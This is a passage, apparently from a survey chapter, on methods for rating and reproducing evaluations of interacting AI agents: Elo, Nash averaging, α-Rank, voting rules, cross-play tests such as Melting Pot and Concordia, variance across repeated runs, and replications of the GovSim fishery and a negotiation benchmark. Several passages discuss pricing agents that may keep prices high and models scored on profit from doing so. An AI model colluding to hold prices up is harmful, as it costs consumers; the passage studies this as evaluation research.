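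Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when the agents don't beat each other in a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, the Elo ratings give A only a 63% chance of beating C.

An evaluator can check whether Elo suits a set of results by adding up the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), around every trio of agents, where p is each agent's win rate against the next. Elo can reproduce the win rates exactly only if every sum is zero. In the 70% cycle, the sum is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54. Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent extra numbers to represent cycles. It picked the right favourite in all three Go pairings, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that someone can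 still manipulate its ratings by adding copies of an agent.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* to ignore duplicates. It needs a win rate for every pair of agents, and works as follows:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds, so that an even match scores 0.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of agents to send into a match. A player's payoff is the average log-odds of its agent winning.
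3. Find a mix that no other mix beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of the imagined game. If several mixes qualify, take the most even one.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mix.

In the 70% cycle, the mix is one third of each agent and every rating is 0. Adding a copy of C changes the mix to one third A, one third B and one sixth for each C, but every rating is still 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies never changes the ratings.

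But the ratings can change sharply when the results barely change. In an example adapted from theirs, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and tie. If A wins 50.1% instead, A is the favourite against everyone, so the mix consists entirely of A and only results against A count. C is then rated almost level with A, and B is last even though it still beats C 82% of the time. A few lucky games between A and C could decide which ranking an evaluator publishes.

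A similar method rates agents on a set of tasks by letting an imagined opponent choose the hardest mix of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied with the best agents. They took this as a sign that the suite favours games that AI systems play well. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method ignores most of the evidence. With eight agents, their calculation put all the weight on four of the 54 games. When they added human and random players, the weight again fell on four games, but only one was from the original four. The method also needs scores in comparable units. With raw scores, all the weight would have gone to a skiing game whose scores are very large negative numbers.

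This objection matters for interacting agents because co-players can take the place of tasks. A rating that counts only the most difficult co-players is useful to someone worried about adversaries, but it is a poor guide to how an agent will perform on an ordinary day in a market.

### α-Rank and the choice of equilibrium

Nash averaging works only for two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It therefore doesn't work for the pricing test, which has four sellers who can all profit from high prices. Games like this may have several equilibria that imply different ratings. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one to use for rating drivers. Finding an equilibrium can also take too much computing to be practical.

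Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, avoid choosing an equilibrium by modelling how agents would replace one another over time. The input is the average payoff to each player in every possible line-up. The simplest version imagines a population of m individuals that all use the same agent until one switches to a different agent. If the newcomer's payoff is higher by Δ, the chance that it takes over is

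(1 − e^(−αΔ)) ÷ (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero. A larger α makes the population more sensitive to differences in payoff. The method calculates these chances for every possible switch and works out how much time the population spends with each agent in the long run. That share of time is the agent's score. For games with different roles, α-Rank uses one population per role and scores whole line-ups.

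α-Rank gives a unique result and handles cycles and games with more than two players. In the 70% cycle with a large α, C replaces A, B replaces C, and A replaces B, so the population spends a third of its time on each agent. But adding a copy of an agent can change the ranking. With a second copy of C, the population leaves A twice as quickly because two agents can now replace it. The population then spends 20% of its time on A, 40% on B and 20% on each copy of C, so B ranks first, as it did under Elo.

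A high score means that an agent would persist, but the agent may still be undesirable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With a large α, the method ranks mutual defection first. The ranking shows which behaviour would spread, so an evaluator looking for cooperative agents needs a different measure.

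α-Rank is better suited to comparing combinations of agents that were not trained together. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, separately trained agents in several styles of play for a shared graph-colouring task, then used α-Rank to find which combinations of styles were stable.

#### Noisy and missing matches

With a large α, only the direction of each difference matters. A 51% win rate counts the same as 99%, so a small measurement error can reverse a switch and change the whole ranking. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games are enough to prevent this. For a two-player game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the number per line-up is

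(8 ÷ Δ²) × ln(4S ÷ δ).

Here Δ is the smallest difference in payoff that the method has to detect, S is the number of line-ups and δ is the acceptable chance of error. The 70% cycle has nine line-ups (counting each seat order and each agent against itself) and a Δ of 0.4. Limiting the chance of error to 5% then takes about 330 games per line-up. If the win rates were 52% instead, Δ would be 0.04 and each line-up would need about 33,000 games. These are conservative upper limits, so fewer games may be enough.

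Rowland and colleagues also propose an adaptive procedure that keeps playing only the matches where it is still uncertain which agent has the higher payoff. It cannot settle a comparison between two agents with exactly equal payoffs, so an evaluator should remove known copies of agents first.

To handle the remaining uncertainty, they calculate the highest and lowest score each agent could have, given the plausible range of every result. The same approach works for matches that never took place. For example, say A beats B and B beats C, but A and C have not met. If A would beat C, A gets all of the long-run time. If C would beat A, each agent gets a third. A's score is therefore between 33% and 100%, and reporting that range is better than guessing the missing result.

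The number of possible line-ups grows quickly with the number of players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used α-Rank to compare 16 algorithms, with at least 100 games for each of the 136 pairings in two-player games. For games with more players, it aimed for about 17,100 games in total. With four players, 16 algorithms can form 3,876 line-ups, so each would get only four or five games on average.

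### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task or game is a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores from different tasks don't need a common scale, because only the order within each task counts.

An agent that beats every other agent in a majority of votes is a *Condorcet winner*. Some rules, such as Copeland's, which counts how many opponents each agent beats, always rank such an agent first. The Borda count, which awards points for each place, may not. But under the Borda count, unlike Copeland's rule, if two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, combining them always produces that winner too. No rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both this consistency and first place for a Condorcet winner.

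Whether agents are ranked by games won or by opponents beaten can decide which one comes first. In Ananda Kumar's playoff between 20 trained agents, one agent had the second-highest share of games won, at 53.9%, but ranked ninth by opponents beaten because it lost to 11 of its 19 opponents. It won easily against some opponents and lost narrowly to others.

*Maximal lotteries* avoid the conflict between the two properties by returning probabilities instead of a single winner. The calculation resembles Nash averaging, but uses the margin of votes between two agents instead of the log-odds. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, agents in a cycle share the probability, and copies of an agent split its share without affecting the other agents' shares. Lanctot and colleagues favour this method. To produce a full ranking, they remove the winners and repeat it on the remaining agents.

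They also tested how well several rules predict games between people, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. They repeatedly ranked players on most of the games, then predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors, and approval voting, which counted top-two or top-three finishes, also beat Elo. The Borda count did worse than Elo, so using a voting rule was not enough by itself to improve predictions.

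Like Nash averaging, maximal lotteries can change sharply after a small change in the data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. Model 1 gets all the probability if English speakers make up 51% of users, but at 49%, models 1 and 3 get almost half each. An evaluator of interacting agents would face the same problem if the mix of co-players changed slightly.

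#### Whether duplicates should count

Nash averaging ignores duplicate tasks and duplicate agents, whereas voting methods deliberately count every task, including duplicates. Lanctot and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs some way to give important tasks more weight. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) reply that counting duplicates is unsafe when anyone can submit a prompt to a leaderboard.

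For interacting agents, whether copies should affect a rating depends on what the copies represent. If 90% of the sellers in a marketplace run the same model, a new seller will mostly meet that model, and the new seller's rating should reflect this. But if a developer uploaded 50 versions of an agent to a tournament, the number of versions isn't evidence of how common that agent will be in deployment. The evaluator can handle both cases by removing the accidental copies, then weighting the remaining co-players by how often the agent being rated is likely to meet them.

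### Game-theoretic ratings of language models

Most work since 2025 that applies these methods to language models compares their answers to prompts. Liu and colleagues treated this comparison as a game with three players, one choosing a prompt and the other two each choosing a model. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare 17 models' answers to 500 prompts. They then added duplicates of prompts on which the top-rated model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 duplicates, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500.

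To get this result, Liu and colleagues had to choose among many equilibria without letting duplicates affect the choice. The usual method of choosing the most even equilibrium failed because duplicates change which equilibrium is most even. Their solution measures how similar two options are and treats near-copies as one. Since the judge was also a contestant, the experiment is good evidence about duplicates but weak evidence about which model is best. Without the added prompts, most models were within a place or two of their Elo rank.

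*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose ratings don't change when copies of an agent are added, in games with any number of players and any payoffs. In this method, a hypothetical coordinator recommends an agent to each player. An agent's rating is what a player would gain on average by always using that agent instead of following the recommendations. The method picks recommendations that make the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats this for the rest. Different recommendations can give the same gains, so there is no need to choose among equilibria.

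On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, the method ranked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B joint first. Each was strong on a different task. The tie fairly describes models with different strengths, though it may frustrate a buyer who wants one winner.

In principle, deviation ratings would also work for the four-seller pricing test, but they would rate models on whatever the evaluator used as the payoff. If that were profit, a model might rate well for keeping prices high, which is the behaviour the evaluator was worried about.

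Khalaf and colleagues addressed the jumps in maximal lotteries by choosing the probabilities that do best under the least favourable mix of users. On data from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two answers, the ordinary method chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their robust version spread its choice over four models and did better for the language group it served worst, but slightly worse for the groups it served best. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) instead lets the mix of models vary with the context.

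Models can also vote. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models ranked one another's answers. The Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the ranking that disagrees least with all the votes, matched human rankings best.

Unlike these language-model comparisons, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) has the models respond to each other's moves. It reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with classic scripted strategies. Successful strategies spread from one phase to the next, so the mix of opponents changed during each tournament. One tournament added a random player in every phase to stop the population from settling. A model's success in these tournaments depends partly on which scripted strategies the organisers included at the start.

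### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

A rating summarises only the matches that were played, so measuring how an agent behaves with agents it didn't train with requires including such matches. *Self-play* tests an agent with copies of itself or its training partners, while *cross-play* pairs it with agents from separate training runs. The results form a table with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else.

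An agent can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than in self-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. One type of agent scored about 24 out of 25 in self-play but only about 2.5 with partners from other training runs of the same algorithm. Each pair had developed private conventions about what its hints meant. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents also depended on familiar partners.

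#### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a standard test. Developers train a *focal population*, the agents under test, in a game, such as one where players share a limited resource. The evaluator then puts some of them in the same game with a *background population* of agents they did not meet in training. The score is the average reward of the focal agents only.

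In some scenarios, focal agents are the majority and meet a few unfamiliar visitors, while in others they are the visitors. In the pricing test, the evaluator might put three copies of model X in a market with one scripted seller that always undercuts, then one copy of X in a market with three such sellers. The first market shows whether the copies of X keep their prices high when one new seller undercuts them, and the second shows how X adapts to an established price war.

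Leibo and colleagues tested agents trained with standard algorithms on the original suite of more than 80 scenarios and found weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not revealed. An agent that succeeds with familiar partners therefore may not have learned a general social skill.

Using the same background population for every entrant also prevents new entries from changing old scores, as they can under Elo. The scores still depend on which background agents the designers built and how many scenarios of each kind they included. Reporting results for each scenario separately makes those choices visible.

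#### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS applied this approach to language-model agents. Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe their actions in ordinary language and another language model, acting as game master, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

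Entrants wrote agents for situations in which cooperation could benefit everyone but individual interests partly conflicted, such as haggling over a price, agreeing on a pub and organising a labour strike. The organisers tested the agents with unfamiliar partners and in unfamiliar versions of the situations. Smith and colleagues found that the agents fell far short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

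This design tests more of what a deployed agent would face than a matrix game does, but its scores are harder to interpret. A low score for persuasion may come from an unpersuasive agent, a stubborn partner or a game master that misjudged the conversation. Replacing one of the three at a time would help identify the cause.

#### Strong against peers, weak against outsiders

Ananda Kumar compared five training recipes for the card game and tested the best 20 agents in a playoff against one another and in games against outside opponents. One recipe, A-plus, had agents play fixed opponents more often and earlier versions of themselves less often. Its agents did best against all four outside opponents (the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models), but finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Someone choosing a recipe from the playoff alone would have rejected the one that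 did best against outsiders. Each recipe had only one training seed, so the finding needs repeating before anyone generalizes from it.

### Comparing two tests

Evaluators can compare tests as well as agents, by checking whether two tests rank the same agents similarly. The five recipes give a small example, with 1 as the best rank:

| Recipe | Against language models | Against other trained agents |
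|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 1 | 4 |
| B-grpo | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| B-ppo | 4 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 3 |

*Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here the tests put six of the ten pairs in the same order and four in opposite orders, so tau is 0.2. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With five items, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, so 0.2 is compatible with almost any true relationship.

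#### Correcting for unreliable tests

Two tests can also disagree because both are noisy. If their scores have a correlation of r, and their reliabilities are R₁ and R₂, the estimated correlation without measurement error is

r ÷ √(R₁ × R₂).

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. Suppose two collusion tests of the same models have an observed correlation of 0.42 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The corrected correlation is 0.42 ÷ √0.42, or about 0.65. The tests may have considerably more in common than the observed correlation suggests, but even error-free versions would not be interchangeable.

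The correction assumes that the errors are random, unrelated to the models' true scores and independent between the two tests. The last assumption can easily fail. If both tests use the same judge model and it favours one developer's style, its errors will push both sets of scores in the same direction. This makes the observed correlation too high, and the correction raises it further.

The correction also assumes that the reliabilities cover the relevant sources of error and come from a comparable group of models. Repeating a test with the same co-players measures noise between runs, but not the effect of choosing those co-players. If another reasonable set of co-players would rank the models differently, the reliability is overestimated for claims about behaviour with strangers, and the correction will be too small.

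A corrected correlation is also less precise than it looks. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to 0.83. The correction divides both ends by 0.65, which gives a range from −0.44 to 1.28, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the two reliabilities.

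## Repeating the same test

To correct a correlation for unreliable tests, an evaluator needs to know how reliable each test is. They can find out by running the same configuration again and seeing how much the result changes.

### Where the variation comes from

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a language model picks its words, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word. Many researchers use temperature 0 to get identical runs, but rounding can still make the runs differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Rounding to three digits at each step, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding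 difference may change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

Timing also matters when agents interact. If two agents work in parallel and post their messages as soon as they finish, a slow server can determine which message a third agent reads first. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), a study of debates between different models, used synchronous rounds, in which all the agents answer before any reads the others' new answers.

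Tools and the harness add more variation. Search results change, services slow down, and the harness controls how often to retry. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, stopped each attempt after 120 seconds and counted timeouts as wrong answers. This is realistic, since users also face slow services, but it means that heavy traffic can lower an agent's score. Graders can be inconsistent as well. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a single-agent memory test six times at temperature 0, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. It lists the automatic judge's decisions on borderline answers among the likely causes.

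A provider may withdraw a hosted model or change it without changing its name. Twenty runs in one afternoon won't reveal such a change. An evaluator who plans to compare results months apart can repeat a small reference test on each date and check whether its result has shifted.

### Repeated tests of single agents

Some of the largest repeated tests involve single agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. They tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

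Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was often about 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent is weak evidence of progress.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any pairing of model and harness. It also changed how well some agents worked. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore test a worse agent than the one people use, and still get different results each time.

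Results vary more on individual tasks than in a score averaged over 500 tasks. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks (*pass@5*) and all five succeeded on 15.5% (*pass^5*). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore succeed reliably on some tasks and almost never on others, with unpredictable results on the rest. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) also found a substantial gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time in a deployed system that answers companies' questions from documents.

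#### Intraclass correlation across attempts

Mustahsan and colleagues measured this pattern with the intraclass correlation (ICC), applied to repeated attempts at the same question instead of agents in the same run:

ICC = variance between questions ÷ (variance between questions + variance between attempts at the same question).

A value near 1 means an agent tends to succeed every time on some questions and fail every time on others. A value near 0 means knowing the question helps little in predicting whether a given attempt will succeed.

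Most agents attempted each question 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o with search answered 6.6% of questions correctly with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance was between attempts at the same question. GPT-5 with search reached 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on more structured tasks, but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

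Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. This rule is too strict, because the ICC depends on the questions as well as the agent. An agent that solves every question 95% of the time has an ICC of 0, since the questions don't differ in difficulty for it. An agent that always solves the same half of the questions and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1. Most people would prefer the first agent. It is better to report accuracy and the variance between attempts separately.

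#### Same verdict, different actions

Repeated runs can get the same score in different ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, running each model ten times per task with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs the agents gave them. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Variation in the inputs did not predict failure, probably because much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice".

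In other settings, the details of an agent's actions matter. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated tests of clinical agents five times and found that agents sometimes placed different orders under identical conditions, in a few cases for a different medication or dose. In 38 groups of repeated runs, the orders differed but the verdict was the same, so these groups would appear perfectly consistent if judged by pass rate alone. Every run failed in 36 of them.

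### Repeated runs of groups

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each. The systems had three to six agents and did jobs such as analysing stocks, planning travel and writing marketing plans. For each pair of runs, the researchers compared which agents had called which, and in what order.

The first comparison divides the number of calling relationships that appear in both runs by the number that appear in either. If a planner calls a researcher and the researcher calls a writer in both runs, but the writer calls a checker in only one, the score is 2/3. The average was 0.86. The second comparison finds the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both runs and divides its length by that of the longer run. The average was 0.65, so the agents usually worked with the same partners but often in a different order. A travel planner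 scored 1.0 on both because its harness forced the agents to take turns.

Ma and colleagues compared the effects of architecture and model choice by running three systems on the same tasks with six different models. CRAG looks up information and answers directly, Plan-and-Execute divides a task into steps, and LATS searches through alternative solutions.

| | CRAG | Plan-and-Execute | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
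| Similarity of call order across models | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Median cost per task | $0.0010 | $0.0126 | $0.0101 |
| Median duration | 42.8 s | 101.5 s | 32.3 s |

They conclude that architecture affects reproducibility more than the model does. This is plausible, since agents with few choices have few ways to differ. But they compared only three architectures, and the model mattered in one of them, Plan-and-Execute, where GPT-4o mini took a consistent path that differed from the other models' paths. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee quality, because agents forced to take turns can repeat the same mistake.

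Cost and duration were less consistent across repeated runs than calling relationships were. The middle half of Plan-and-Execute's durations ranged from 30.6 to 356.6 seconds, although some of that spread probably comes from differences between tasks. Repeated runs can also fail without a visible error. About 75% of the failures Ma and colleagues recorded were answers that looked plausible but were unusable, so counting crashes would miss most of them.

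#### Message content

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* compared what agents talk about from run to run. Groups of three models talked without an assigned topic. The researchers converted the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and measured the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

The same broad pattern recurred across 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, three for each of five models. The second half stayed close to the opening, at an average distance of 0.192 (standard deviation 0.056). But separate conversations could settle on different content. In the 200-round experiments at temperature 0, the average distance between runs was 0.45 for Phi-4 and 0.27 for GPT-4-mini. Some of this distance may come from the harness randomising the turn order. At temperature 2, Phi-4's vocabulary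 was about 36 times larger, yet the distance between its runs fell to 0.02. Text that random may be so incoherent that the measure scores it all as similar.

These distances are rough because most of the shorter experiments had three runs per condition. Three runs form three pairs, but each run belongs to two of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Some error bars are also too narrow because they treat 60 ten-round segments from three runs as separate observations. When the researchers checked six runs per model, the uncertainty fell. The recurring plateau is therefore better supported than any particular distance between runs.

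#### Making runs identical

A deterministic system can remove the variation altogether. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of models deliberate on 12 policy scenarios. Exact reruns were identical on a deterministic system that the researchers hosted themselves, but committees of commercial hosted models gave varying results even at temperature 0.

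Identical runs help find bugs, but they add no statistical evidence. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), some pairs of small models at temperature 0 followed the same course in all 100 simulations of a game, so those simulations count as a single observation of that starting point. Shimao and colleagues' deterministic system gave perfectly repeatable results, but they were not robust, because small changes of wording that kept the meaning often altered the final decision.

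### When the average describes no run

Suppose that in batch A of the pricing test, sellers end at the monopoly price in ten of the twenty runs and at the competitive price in the other ten. The average index is 0.50, but no run is near 0.50. A regulator who reads only the average might wrongly expect moderately high prices in every market.

The effect of a new rule is also ambiguous. Hiding rivals' prices lowered the average index from 0.50 to 0.25, and this could happen in two ways:

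| | Visible prices | Hidden prices |
|---|---|---|
| Every market moves | 20 runs near 0.50 | 20 runs near 0.25 |
| Fewer markets reach the monopoly price | 10 runs at 1, 10 at 0 | 5 runs at 1, 15 at 0 |

The rule helps consumers in every market in the first case, but in the second it makes high prices less common without lowering them where they occur. The second case also needs more evidence, because if the rule had no effect, a difference at least as large as 10 of 20 against 5 of 20 would arise by chance about 19% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Tight clusters around 0.50 and 0.25 would leave little doubt that the rule had an effect.

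Repeated runs of the same test can fall into distinct groups, which an average hides. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, put three agents using DeepSeek-V3 and two using GPT-4o mini in a simulated fishery that could last up to 12 months. The fishery collapsed after 3 months in one run and 4 in another, and lasted all 12 in a third. The average, 6.3 months, doesn't match any of the runs. An evaluator should plot every run and, if the runs fall into distinct groups, report the share in each group.

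### Reproducing published results

#### The GovSim fishery

Curvo and colleagues retested GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a resource, such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and simultaneously, then see one another's choices and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The agents can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each.

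Piatti and colleagues reported that only the most powerful models could sustain the resource, and that agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way ("universalization").

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery three times per setup with eight of the original models. Each model passed or failed as it had originally. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months, and the other six collapsed within two months. The universalization prompt again helped several weaker models, including GPT-3.5, which lasted 12 months instead of one. Three runs are enough to confirm differences this large, but not to estimate how often a borderline group survives. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced most of the results, including those on model size.

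The broader claims held up less well. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a newer model with only 14 billion parameters, could sustain the resource. The original observations may have been correct, but the claim that "only the largest models" could do so described the models available at the time.

Silverio and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of the universalization prompt came from its numbers. The prompt includes the amount agents can take before the resource shrinks, so it gives them the answer to a calculation as well as a moral principle. The improvement was real, but the original explanation for it was probably wrong. Repeating the original test could not have shown this, because every run would have included the number.

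#### A negotiation benchmark

Two teams retested a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024. Six parties with secret preferences negotiate over a building project with 720 possible deals. One party leads the talks and proposes the final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum score.

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) confirmed that larger models generally did better. They then asked the lead negotiator to propose a deal on its own after reading the rules. With GPT-4o mini, this worked in nine out of ten games, compared with eight out of ten when all six agents negotiated. Ten games are too few to say which method is better, but enough to show that success doesn't require negotiation. The benchmark's score therefore has weak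 construct validity as a measure of negotiating skill.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, got 11 successes in 20 games (55%) with GPT-4o mini, while García and colleagues got 80%. With so few games, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the true rates were equal. The teams had also repaired the code differently. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed a rule that made the lead negotiator easier to satisfy, and stopped the program from substituting an earlier deal when the final one was invalid.

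The teams even disagreed about how many of the 720 deals in the basic game were acceptable. García and colleagues counted 77, while Carrasco Pollo and colleagues counted 55, although the count is simple arithmetic on a fixed table of preferences. The looser rule for the lead negotiator might explain the difference.

Another finding reversed. In the original study, telling one party without a veto to be greedy lowered GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 57%. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' version, a greedy party raised the rate from 55% to 80% for GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% for Qwen2.5-72B. They still conclude that greed harms the group. That holds when the lead negotiator or everyone is greedy, but not in this case.

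A model's name may not be enough to identify it, either. Llama 2 13B succeeded in 57% of the original games, but a compressed version that stored its numbers with fewer digits succeeded in 30% of the games run by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues. In García and colleagues' test, the model failed to complete 80% of its games. Compression, prompts and scoring repairs could all have contributed to these differences.

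### What to archive

These teams lost time to missing or broken materials. Curvo and colleagues had to fix GovSim's setup files, and both negotiation teams had to reconstruct prompts that the original authors had not released. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) includes a checklist for releasing a study of debating agents, and many of its items apply more widely. For another team to repeat a multi-agent run, the archive should contain:

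- the exact identifier of every model, including the judge, with the dates of use and, for downloaded models, the weights and numerical precision
- every prompt in full, including the agents' assigned roles
- the harness and scoring code, with software versions, time limits, retry rules and the rules for reading agents' answers
- temperature settings, random seeds, starting conditions and speaking order
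- every message, tool call and tool response, with its time and recipients
- the outcome of every run, including failed and discarded ones.

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* released recorded conversations and programs that recalculate its main results without using the original analysis code. These programs can catch errors that rerunning the original code would repeat. The paper also reports that each condition in one dataset contains all 4,500 expected entries (300 questions × 3 agents × 5 rounds), so readers can check that nothing is missing.

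After a provider withdraws a model, others can still use such an archive to check the scoring, apply a new judge or redo the statistics. It also preserves tool responses that a live website may no longer give. But it can't show how the model would have answered a message it never received. If a researcher replaces one seller in a recorded pricing run and the new seller sets a different price, the other three sellers' recorded replies no longer apply. The archive also can't provide new runs, so if the original team did only three runs, nobody can measure the variation more precisely.

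In very small games, a table of the model's choice probabilities like Flint and colleagues' would let others simulate new groups after the model is no longer available. For anything larger, the test can be repeated later only if someone keeps a working copy of the model.

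## How results change with prompts, network and model mix

An evaluation can give the same result every time and still depend on a choice that seemed unimportant, such as whether the prompt uses bullet points. Repeating an unchanged test can't reveal this. Evaluators need a *robustness audit*, in which they make planned changes to the test and check which conclusions still hold.

### Rewriting a persona

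In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Both copies had the same persona, which told them to maximise their long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and stay competitive. The team wrote this persona as prose, a bulleted list and a table, and completed 30 runs with each version.

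Changing the prose to a list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A follow-up in October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, puts GPT-5.2's drop at 75.2 points, from 98.2% to 23.0%, and also gives the effect of the table:

| Model | Prose to list | Prose to table |
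|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

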